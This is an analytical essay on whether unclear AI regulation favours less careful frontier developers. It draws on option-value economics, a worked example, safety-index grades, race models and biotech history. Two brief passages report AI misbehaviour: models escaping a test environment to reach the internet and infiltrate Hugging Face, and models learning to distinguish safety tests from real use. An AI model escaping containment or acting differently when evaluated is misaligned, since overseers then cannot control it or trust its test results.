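# Does regulatory uncertainty move frontier AI toward developers with weaker safety cultures?

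## The question and how to test it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a handful of companies do this, most of them American or Chinese, and governments are still writing the laws that apply to them. These companies often have to decide whether to train or release a model before they can know what the law will require. The selection claim is that this uncertainty shifts activity toward developers with weaker safety cultures. On this view, developers that take danger and the law seriously wait for the rules to become clear, while others go ahead, move abroad or release their models in ways the rules do not cover.

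If the claim is true, a government that keeps its rules vague to stay flexible is moving frontier AI development toward the companies it has most reason to worry about. If it is false, a company that asks for "clarity" may just be asking for lighter rules.

The claim requires that rules are unclear, that activity shifts between developers as a result, and that the developers who gain are less careful than those who lose. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Unclear rules might delay every developer equally, in which case nothing shifts, or business might move to an equally careful developer. The usual argument that less careful developers gain is based on exposure, meaning the money, customers, licences and reputation a developer stands to lose if a court or regulator later judges its conduct unlawful. A company with more exposure has more reason to wait.

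"Activity" also needs defining, because people often mistake evidence of one kind of shift for evidence of another. A developer may go jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, operate or answer to a regulator because of the rules there. It can do this without moving its engineers. It may also carry out an offshore training run, training a model outside its home country or main market for legal reasons. Neither step avoids a market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells or offers a product in a country, wherever it was made. A developer can also change how it releases a model. In a closed release, it offers the model only through its own service, where it can monitor users or cut them off. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model. Activity can also shift without any developer moving, when customers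 of a developer that waited switch to one that didn't.

### Unclear, strict, absent and erratic rules

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule will require, whether it applies, or how the authorities will enforce it. For example, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI and chose not to publish it. A developer that has not seen the framework knows that a test exists but not how to pass it.

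Strictness is how much a rule demands once its meaning is known. China has required security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for clearance. Such a wait is a heavy demand, but a company that knows about it can plan for it.

Sometimes there is no rule. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that in the United States and much of the world AI was on course to spread "with very few tailored governance mechanisms". The Trump administration has called on the industry to police itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). The absence of rules creates no uncertainty as long as everyone expects it to last, but it does when developers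 expect a law or a lawsuit and cannot predict the result.

Enforcement is erratic when the authorities act against one company but not another, or in one month but not the next. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a model it had released days earlier. OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before launching it publicly on July 9, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some AI executives who had backed deregulation called this ad hoc crackdown worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

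Erratic enforcement adds to uncertainty because nobody can predict who will receive the next order, but it needs a different remedy from unclear wording. Publishing a text clarifies the wording but doesn't stop an agency from applying clear rules selectively. Strictness needs a different response again, because if developers leave over a strict rule, making it clearer will only help them decide to leave sooner.

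### Safety culture and how outsiders judge it

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to describe something missing from a whole organisation, not just from the operators on shift. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give nuclear safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority.

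Aviation contributed the idea that people must be able to report danger without being ruined for it. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. In response, the United States set up a confidential reporting system in 1976, run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

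For an AI developer, safety culture means the habits, incentives and procedures by which the organisation finds, reports and acts on danger, even when it loses something by doing so. That last condition matters most, because almost any company will act on danger when it has nothing to lose.

Outsiders cannot observe a developer's safety habits directly, so they look for evidence of them. One source is the published safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which precautions. Another is the system card, which is released with a model and describes the tests its developer ran and their results. Developers produce both documents themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

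Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a developer that never checked for incidents would have a clean record. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. That looks terrible, but a healthy safety culture produces this kind of disclosure. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the United States was still building a federal channel for such reports in October, when a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, gave the official Emil Michael the job of setting one up.

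Outside testing depends least on what companies choose to say. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* holds results for 78 model releases on benchmarks whose questions the firm keeps private. One benchmark estimates the chance that a single attack will get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The estimate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. These figures describe a model, not the organisation that developed it. Models are also learning to tell a safety test from real use, a newer problem for such figures that Fattahi (2026) describes in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

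The best-known attempt to put all this together is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

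| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | No |
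| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The grades are low everywhere, and no developer did better than D+ on existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for models that match or exceed human abilities. The institute also found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. For the selection claim, this means that a ranking shows only which developers were more careful than others at one date, and a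 developer that ranks higher may still not be careful.

The larger problem is that the index rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey hold the top five places, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. Dropping the information-sharing domain and averaging the other five grades hardly changes the order, but those grades also rest largely on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, that it finds poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that its method may undervalue safety culture in particular. The index would therefore underrate a secretive developer with good habits and overrate one with good documents and bad habits. Meta comes close to the second case, because its whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well while the reviewers complain that the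 company enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent.

The grades for current harms show how much the choice of evidence matters. That domain includes four outside benchmarks of model behavior, and in it Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C-, well ahead of Meta and one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the index, though, the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they must follow, not their own leadership. Even so, nationality is plainly a poor proxy for safety culture, since the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French.

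### Who says that rules drive developers away

AI companies have been warning for years that the wrong rules will push development elsewhere. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on an AI action plan, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that China could benefit from American companies having to obey "overly burdensome state laws". The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 741 state AI bills pending at the time (Fortune, 2025). Google asked the federal government to pre-empt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules (TechTarget). OpenAI also warned, in a statement quoted by Abiri, that "regulatory arbitrage" would move development to places with minimal oversight. Politicians have made the same argument. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, 2026).

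These warnings mix several causes. A burdensome law is strict but not necessarily unclear. A patchwork of fifty state laws may be strict, unclear, or merely expensive to keep track of. In a 2025 submission to the British government, which Abiri also quotes, OpenAI said that companies choose where to train models by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and only the first of those is about uncertainty. Anthropic warned the White House that an energy shortage might force American developers to relocate overseas.

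The companies also have interests, and their message has changed. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for strict limits on the same day. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial lead. None of this makes the warnings in either direction false, but a company's account of why it or its rivals might move is weak evidence until somebody checks it against what they did.

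Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, offers the fullest reply. Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. According to Abiri, this belief needs three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that oversight slows developers down badly, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. The threat that developers will move abroad falls under the second assumption, and Abiri thinks it is overstated. China, the supposed haven, has binding rules of its own. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Abiri attributes Europe's technology gap far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy than to digital regulation.

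Abiri then goes further and argues that clear rules attract money and speed up work. The evidence comes mostly from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. It cut the time needed for authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
- The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, beginning in 1992.
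- In a survey of institutional investors, 57% named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would make the market grow, and 52% named regulatory uncertainty as their top concern.

This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than Abiri's confident tone implies. The firms that finished the sandbox may have been better to begin with. The drug reforms also brought in fees that paid for reviewing, so the extra money may have sped up reviews as much as the clearer rules did. The investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. Abiri also concedes that bad rules do damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

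The two sides agree about uncertainty more than they seem to. Abiri writes that "uncertain liability creates paralysis", and any company lobbyist would agree. They disagree about how strict the rules should be. Neither side offers evidence for the last part of the selection claim, which is about who gains. If uncertainty paralyzes all developers equally, it gives none of them an advantage.

### Four questions for every case

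A story about a developer that left, or a rival that surged ahead, supports the selection claim only if it holds up against four questions. These questions apply equally to AI and to older industries that had a period of unclear law.

1. Was the cause uncertainty, and not strictness, price or politics? Timing is often the best clue. If doubt drove the shift, it should begin when the doubt begins and ease once the authorities explain themselves, even if they demand just as much as before. Baidu's six-month wait shows how easily the causes blur. The company unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023, and China's rules for generative AI took effect only that August, so what looks like the price of a strict rule was partly a wait for an unfinished one.

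2. Did the activity itself move, or only an address, a release or customers? A new holding company in another country changes who collects the tax and perhaps who supervises, while the same people go on doing the same work. Withholding a product from one market changes who can use it and nothing about how the developer built it. Customers who switch suppliers do shift revenue, and in time that may shift research, but someone has to show that it did.

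3. Were those who gained less careful, on independent evidence? The evidence has to be independent of the very conduct in dispute. The Future of Life Institute counts a company's signature on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and its stance on safety legislation, among its indicators. Anyone who used the overall grade to show that careless companies refuse the code would be arguing partly in a circle. Test results, incident records and the treatment of whistleblowers make better witnesses. For older industries, so do later findings by courts and regulators.

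4. Would they have gained anyway? A rival may be cheaper, or have more computing power, or simply be catching up. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and a gap closing that fast leaves a lot of growth for unclear rules to take the blame for. The most useful comparison is with a place or a period in which the rules were clear and the same competitors faced each other. Where the less careful developers gained just as much there, uncertainty did not make the difference.

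## Why unclear rules might favour less careful developers

Economists have a good explanation for why companies hold back when the future is unclear, and it fits a developer that has a model ready to launch but doesn't know whether the law will allow it. On its own, this explanation implies only that uncertainty slows developers down. The claim that uncertainty favours less careful developers requires three more conditions, which a small example with invented numbers can illustrate.

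### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worth more to a company than investing now, even when the expected return is higher than the cost, which is the usual test for investing. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates this with an imaginary factory that costs $800 to build and will produce one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. With interest at 10%, building today is worth $300 on average, but waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth an average of $386 in today's money.

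The $86 difference is the value of keeping the choice open. Economists call it option value because it works like a financial option, which lets its holder buy something at a set price but doesn't require it. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck turned the idea into a general theory of how companies invest.

Waiting has this value only if the investment is hard to reverse and the delay brings useful information. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) uses these two assumptions to explain why investment swings so sharply over the business cycle. In an earlier version, Bernanke (1980) shows that a company should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next period will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news doesn't add to the case for waiting.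 A company that waits can still build after good news, but it gains from having waited only if the news is bad, because it has avoided an investment it couldn't reverse.

If the uncertainty isn't going to clear up soon, the company learns nothing by waiting, and Bernanke concludes that such uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to invest.

Launching a model is easier to reverse than building a factory, at least when the developer runs the model on its own service and can switch it off. But the developer can't reverse its legal and reputational exposure from the launch, because switching the model off doesn't cancel a fine or win back customers who have lost trust.

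So far the theory predicts only a pause. In Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013), a company unsure about a one-time tax change stops investing, then carries out the postponed projects once it knows the outcome. If every AI developer behaved like this, an unclear rule would produce a lull followed by a burst of launches, and no developer would gain ground on another.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Developers A and B each have a model ready to launch. A model earns 100 if the law turns out to allow it, but there is a 50% chance that an authority will rule it unlawful after launch. In that case the developer earns nothing and loses what it had at stake, which is 150 for A and 40 for B. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

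| Choice | A (would lose 150) | B (would lose 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | -25 | +30 |
| Wait a year, with no rival | +45 | +45 |
| Wait a year while a rival takes 60% of the market | +18 | +18 |
| Launch now with safeguards, if the ruling takes care into account | +30 | +52 |
| Launch now with safeguards, if the ruling ignores care | -45 | +10 |
| Launch under a clear rule that costs 30 to meet | +70 | +70 |

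If A launches now, it has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 150, for an average of -25. B's average from launching now is +30. If both can wait a year for the ruling and launch only if it is favorable, each has a 50% chance of earning 100 a year late, which is worth about 45 today at a 10% discount rate. Both do better by waiting, so the result is Stokey's pause, which favors neither developer.

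Suppose a rival launches in the meantime and takes 60% of the market from anyone who waits. A developer that waits then has a 50% chance of earning 40, which is worth about 18 today. B launches, because it expects to earn 30 by launching now. A still waits, and would even if the rival took the whole market, because earning nothing is better than the loss of 25 it expects from launching now.

Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. If B launches early, it has a 50% chance of making a mistake that would lose it 40, so its expected loss is 20. Delay would lose B about 5 without a rival and about 32 with one, so B launches early only when there is a rival. A's expected loss from a mistake is 75, which is more than it would lose by waiting in either case, so A waits. In general, only developers with less than about 9 at stake would launch early without a rival, and the rival raises that threshold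 to about 64.

Next, suppose a developer can spend 20 on safeguards before it launches. If the authority takes safeguards into account, so that they cut the chance of an adverse ruling from 50% to 20%, launching with them is worth 30 to A. Waiting also becomes more valuable, because A could add the safeguards later if the ruling called for them, but it is worth only about 24, so A launches. B also does better with safeguards, getting 52 instead of 30.

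If the authority ignores how careful a developer is, spending 20 on safeguards doesn't lower the 50% chance of an adverse ruling. Launching is then worth -45 to A, so A stays out of the market. B still launches, but it leaves out the safeguards because it gets 30 without them and only 10 with them.

If a clear rule instead cost 30 to meet and protected anyone who met it from later punishment, both developers would earn 70, so both would launch. A would enter the market even though meeting the rule costs more than the safeguards did. A clear rule could also keep both developers out if it cost more than 100 to meet, but that would be an effect of its strictness.

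B also seems to gain from clarity, earning 70 instead of 30, but this relies on the simplifying assumption that a developer's earnings don't shrink when another enters. If A's arrival halved B's sales, B would earn 20 under the clear rule, less than the 30 it would earn under the unclear one. A company in B's position could therefore have a commercial reason to oppose clarification, even if the clear rule required little of it.

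### What the selection claim needs

The example favors the less careful developer only if three things are true:

1. Careful developers have more exposure than careless ones. With equal exposure, A and B would make the same choice.
2. Waiting costs a developer its market. Otherwise both would wait.
3. Later judgments don't track care. If they did, A could use safeguards to get into the market.

A developer that waits loses the market only if a rival launches first. If A and B were the only developers, B would know that A was never going to launch early, so both would wait. The example therefore needs a third company, C, that is willing to go first. If C is in the same position as B, each would rather wait if the other waits (45 versus 30) and launch if the other launches (30 versus 18). B launches once it thinks there is more than about a 57% chance that C will. Under the same unclear rule,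 two developers with little exposure could therefore both wait if they trusted each other, or both rush ahead if they didn't.

Even without a competitor, B would launch rather than wait if the ruling were more than about five years away. If the ruling is never going to come, B launches at once and A stays out for good. This agrees with Bernanke's point that there is no reason to wait for information that won't arrive. A government that keeps a rule vague indefinitely therefore does more to separate A's choice from B's than one that credibly promises to settle the matter next spring.

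Whether more careful developers get more favourable rulings depends on which legal question is unsettled. Safeguards against misuse may well help a developer in a dispute over whether it took reasonable precautions, but they won't help in a dispute over whether it had the right to copy the books it trained on, and they help little when an agency's decisions depend on politics. In the example, A will launch only if its safeguards bring the chance of an adverse ruling below about 23%, so it isn't enough for the authority to give care a little weight.

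A careful developer may even worsen its legal position by testing its models thoroughly and recording what it finds, because a hostile lawyer can use those records. A developer that never looked for problems has no such records. A ruling that ignored care would then be worse for A than the table suggests.

### Exposure and carelessness are different things

The calculation compares developers only by how much they stand to lose and does not measure their safety culture. It therefore supports the claim that unclear rules favour less careful developers only if developers with more to lose also tend to be more careful.

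Regulatory uncertainty may often move frontier AI toward developers with weaker safety cultures, because more careful developers can have more to lose. A company with a reputation for safety can lose that reputation. A company that sells to banks and hospitals may lose those customers if a court rules against it, and they may also be part of why it was careful in the first place.

But exposure also depends on size, and large developers aren't always careful. Meta got a D+ in the *AI Safety Index* and has one of the largest advertising businesses in the world to protect. If A were a company like Meta and B were a small laboratory with excellent safety habits and little money, the numbers in the table would be the same, but the unclear rule would favor the more careful developer. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a startup with almost nothing has little to lose by taking a legal risk,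 whether its founders are reckless or conscientious. The same is true of a foreign developer with no offices or assets in the country, however well it tests its models.

Unclear rules could also favor careless developers even when all developers are equally exposed. Developers have to estimate the chance of an adverse ruling, and some will do it badly. With the rival in the market, a company with as much at stake as A would launch if it believed the chance was below about 30%, even if the true figure was 50%. An organization that ignores unwelcome warnings from its engineers may also ignore them from its lawyers. But a developer that takes legal risks over copyright could still be cautious about biological weapons.

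### Races, evasion and weak standards

It would be easy to cite three published models in support of the selection claim, but none of them contains an unclear rule.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between the teams ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

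When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, safety is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk. If two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

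The model supports the idea, left out of the worked example, that competition makes developers less careful. But when teams know only their own capability, the most capable team always wins, and it also takes the most precautions because it can do so and still win. Competition therefore lowers every team's safety without giving the least careful an advantage. The model also has no regulator. Its teams are uncertain about capability, and the finding that this uncertainty makes the race safer doesn't apply to uncertainty about the law.

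*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models governments as well as companies. In its game, a government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve their old customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. As an example of evasion, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense, and so avoided copyright liability in Europe. The US government, for its part, has extended its law abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that covers American companies' data wherever they keep it.

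Companies in this game know what the rule demands and weigh that burden against the cost of evading it, so the game is mostly about how strict the rule is. It also touches on exposure to seizure by the state. A carmaker with large physical assets in a country has more to lose that way than a website does, but this difference has nothing to do with how careful either company is. Uncertainty could enter at the end of the game, since a company that moves abroad is betting that the law won't follow it. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. In a shorter account of the work, they mention that Meta and Apple cited legal uncertainty when holding AI models back from Europe, but the game doesn't distinguish an unclear rule from a burdensome one.

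*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product in turn. A generalist creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Both can spend money on performance and safety, and they share the revenue. In the simplest numerical case, with no regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to the product's safety level, for a total of 0.5.

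Suppose the regulator now requires a safety level of 0.4, below the product's current 0.5, but only from the specialist. The generalist knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 from any starting point, so it does best to contribute nothing. The specialist then does the minimum, and safety falls to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that a standard slightly below the unregulated level can reduce safety in this way in a wide range of cases. They also find that standards on both companies, set slightly above what they would do anyway, can raise both safety and profits, because each company can rely on the other to do its share.

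A bad rule can make a frontier developer less careful in this way. However, the regulator announces the exact standard before anyone invests, so the problem comes from how strict the rule is and whom it covers, rather than from uncertainty. There is also only one generalist, so activity can't move from one frontier developer to another. Uncertainty might even reduce the problem, since a generalist that didn't know what the law would require of the specialist couldn't count on the specialist to make up for its own reduced care.

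### Evidence from patents

Some of this theory has been easier to test outside AI. In *What Affects Innovation More*, Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017) asked whether innovation responds more to policy or to uncertainty about policy. They give the example of an energy company choosing between developing better solar cells and better fracking pumps. If one party would subsidize solar power and the other fracking, the company may put off the decision until after the election.

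To test this, they sorted US patents from 1976 to 2010 by the inventors' home country, covering 43 countries. They measured policy by whether the government was left, center or right, and uncertainty by whether the country held a national election that year. They then compared each industry in each country with itself over time, adjusting for economic growth, worldwide trends and the previous year's innovation.

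In the year after an election, patent counts, citations and originality fell by 1.8% to 3.5%. The drop was larger for influential patents than for patents in general, and companies explored less new ground but kept refining what they already had. After 11 very close presidential elections, patents fell by about 4.6% and citations by about 15%. On average, the number of patents was the same whichever side was in power, but patents under right-wing governments received fewer citations and were less original.

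These results are good evidence that uncertainty can hold back innovation whatever the policy turns out to be. They are less useful for comparing uncertainty with strictness, because a left-wing government may have stricter rules than a right-wing one in some industries and looser rules in others. An election also puts many policies in doubt at once, while AI developers often worry about one law or one agency. And the study counts patents by industry and country, so it can't show which companies gained.

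*Policy Uncertainty, Technological Competition, and Industry Dynamism* (Keum, 2020) compares companies, counting one as a laggard if its return on assets was below the median for its industry. It measures US policy uncertainty by how often newspapers wrote about it. When uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, laggards' patents rose by 1.7% and citations to those patents by 3.5%, but their spending on buildings and equipment didn't increase in the same way. Keum argues that leaders can hold their position in a predictable race by matching whatever laggards spend, but that uncertainty makes the result depend more on luck, and a company that is already behind has little to lose by trying.

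That is close to B's position in the worked example, and it suggests that uncertainty can change who is ahead. But Keum ranked companies by profit, which is a poor proxy for care. A company that earns less than its rivals because it spends more on safety testing would also count as a laggard.

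## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA, stem cells and embryo editing

Biotechnology has had several periods when scientists and companies didn't know what the law would allow. Some were decades ago, so historians have read internal company papers and economists have measured what followed. In Massachusetts around 1980, companies chose a city with strict rules partly because those rules were settled. American stem cell scientists had many chances to leave the country, but American research held up. Doctors and entrepreneurs who wanted to alter human embryos did look abroad, mainly because the law at home was clear and against them.

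### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. For example, they can put a human gene into bacteria so that the bacteria make insulin. At first, biologists worried that the technique might create dangerous microbes. Many of them agreed in 1974 to postpone the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to work out precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of academic medical research, turned those precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by how securely a laboratory had to contain them, from P1 (the least restrictive) to P4. They bound scientists who took NIH money, and Congress never extended them to private companies.

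That same month, a Boston newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, the crowded city it shares with MIT. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with Harvard, called public hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause. Accounts of its scope differ. *Current Opinion*, written at the time by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, says the pause covered only P3 and P4 experiments. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history based on city and company archives, says it covered all recombinant DNA work.

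The council also set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and a sociologist. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, deliberated for another 25 hours and agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council enacted nearly all of the board's recommendations in February 1977. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory within the city, banned P4 experiments and created a city biohazards committee. The council also required laboratories to write a procedures manual and train all their staff in safety.

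At first the ordinance drove some work out of the city. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that Cambridge prohibited research the NIH allowed. Harvard's P3 laboratory wasn't finished, so Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, or farther away. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research center. These scientists knew the rules and were avoiding a strict rule or a construction delay. Porton Down was built to handle far more dangerous organisms than Gilbert's, so it wasn't a careless place to go.

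Gilbert was also a founder of Biogen, a company based in Switzerland that began looking for an American site in 1980. One of its investors warned that the Cambridge committee would limit its work. Scheffler found internal documents that show why Biogen chose Cambridge anyway. Its American scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard or MIT. Its vice president for finance had found nothing suitable in neighboring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had concerns of their own. The vice president acknowledged that Cambridge had stricter rules than other parts of the country, but wrote that "the battle" had already been fought there, while the surrounding communities remained uncertain. Biogen's lawyer likewise told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge."

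Cambridge was less predictable than that. The Harvard Crimson reported that two weeks after Biogen announced its plans, the council decided that manufacturing differed from research and recalled the review board to write rules for it. The city had also accidentally repealed its original rules in 1978, and Biogen's letter to the city brought the mistake to light.

Biogen then helped the city write a new ordinance. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and agreed to sterilize its waste before releasing it into the sewers. Its main objection was to an annual permit review, which could have shut the plant after the company had spent millions of dollars on it. The council passed the ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with an annual inspection in place of the review. Biogen's position makes sense in terms of option value, because the company could consider strict rules when deciding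 whether to build, but couldn't account for later changes to them.

The Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, first tried two cities that had no recombinant DNA ordinance. In late 1980 it planned a laboratory in Somerville. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city's aldermen were unwilling to issue a permit, and Somerville looked ready to consider a complete ban. The company moved on to Boston, where residents near the site organized against it and the city adopted rules much like those in Cambridge. It opened there but had no room to expand into manufacturing, and it settled in Cambridge in 1982. The lack of an ordinance gave the company no freedom in either city, because its arrival led Boston to adopt rules and appeared to push Somerville toward considering a ban.

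Companies on both coasts avoided towns with unsettled politics, but those in California went where there was less regulation, while Biogen and the Genetics Institute ended up where there was more. Genentech chose an industrial area of South San Francisco because its managers worried that the public would demand regulation elsewhere, and its general counsel remembered protesters marching in Berkeley. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped the city wouldn't enforce them.

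Biogen's internal papers are better evidence of how much the settled rules mattered in Massachusetts than a press release would be, because executives wrote them to persuade one another and not to please the city. But the papers concern a choice between neighboring towns. Biogen had already chosen the region for its universities, and the only fallback site it thought plausible was ten minutes away by car. *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, by the city health officials Lipson and Chalfen (2000), reports that more than 40 recombinant DNA firms were working in Cambridge by 2000, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted many of them under any reasonable set of rules.

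The industry's later behavior is more telling. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to use for anything else, so companies needed construction loans. Lenders asked the Cambridge biohazards committee for proof that a borrower had been through the city's approval process. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that a banker issuing such a loan cares much more than a venture capitalist about permits and sewers ten years from now. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, began urging other towns to adopt ordinances modeled on the one in Cambridge, and in 2009 it started rating towns from bronze to platinum. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules. But the council wanted favorable rules as well as clear ones. Its model ordinance set terms that suited companies and gave decisions to local health boards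 instead of public hearings.

There is much less evidence about which companies were careful. Cetus hoped that Emeryville wouldn't enforce its rules, which doesn't reflect well on the company, but Biogen had an accident under Cambridge's strict rules. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took water samples from the sewers. Fears about recombinant DNA faded quickly, and no later disaster showed which companies had been taking risks.

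### Stem cell scientists and the threat to leave

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into many types of cell, which makes them promising for treating diseases such as Parkinson's. Scientists first isolated them in the late 1990s. Isolating them usually destroys an embryo, and since 1996 Congress has banned federal funding for research that does this. In August 2000 the NIH announced that it would pay for work on stem cells that others had obtained with private money. It planned to review the first applications on April 25, 2001, but canceled the meeting a few days beforehand because the new Bush administration was reconsidering the policy.

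Scientists then waited more than three months for an answer. On August 9, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. He said there were more than sixty, but five years later only 21 had qualified. The limits lasted until March 2009 (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*).

The Bush policy was restrictive but fairly clear. Furman, Murray and Stern write that the president's order "clarified a period of policy uncertainty". The policy governed federal funding, so scientists could still use private or state money for work it excluded. The months just before the order and the months after August 2010, when a judge blocked federal funding, are more useful as evidence about uncertainty.

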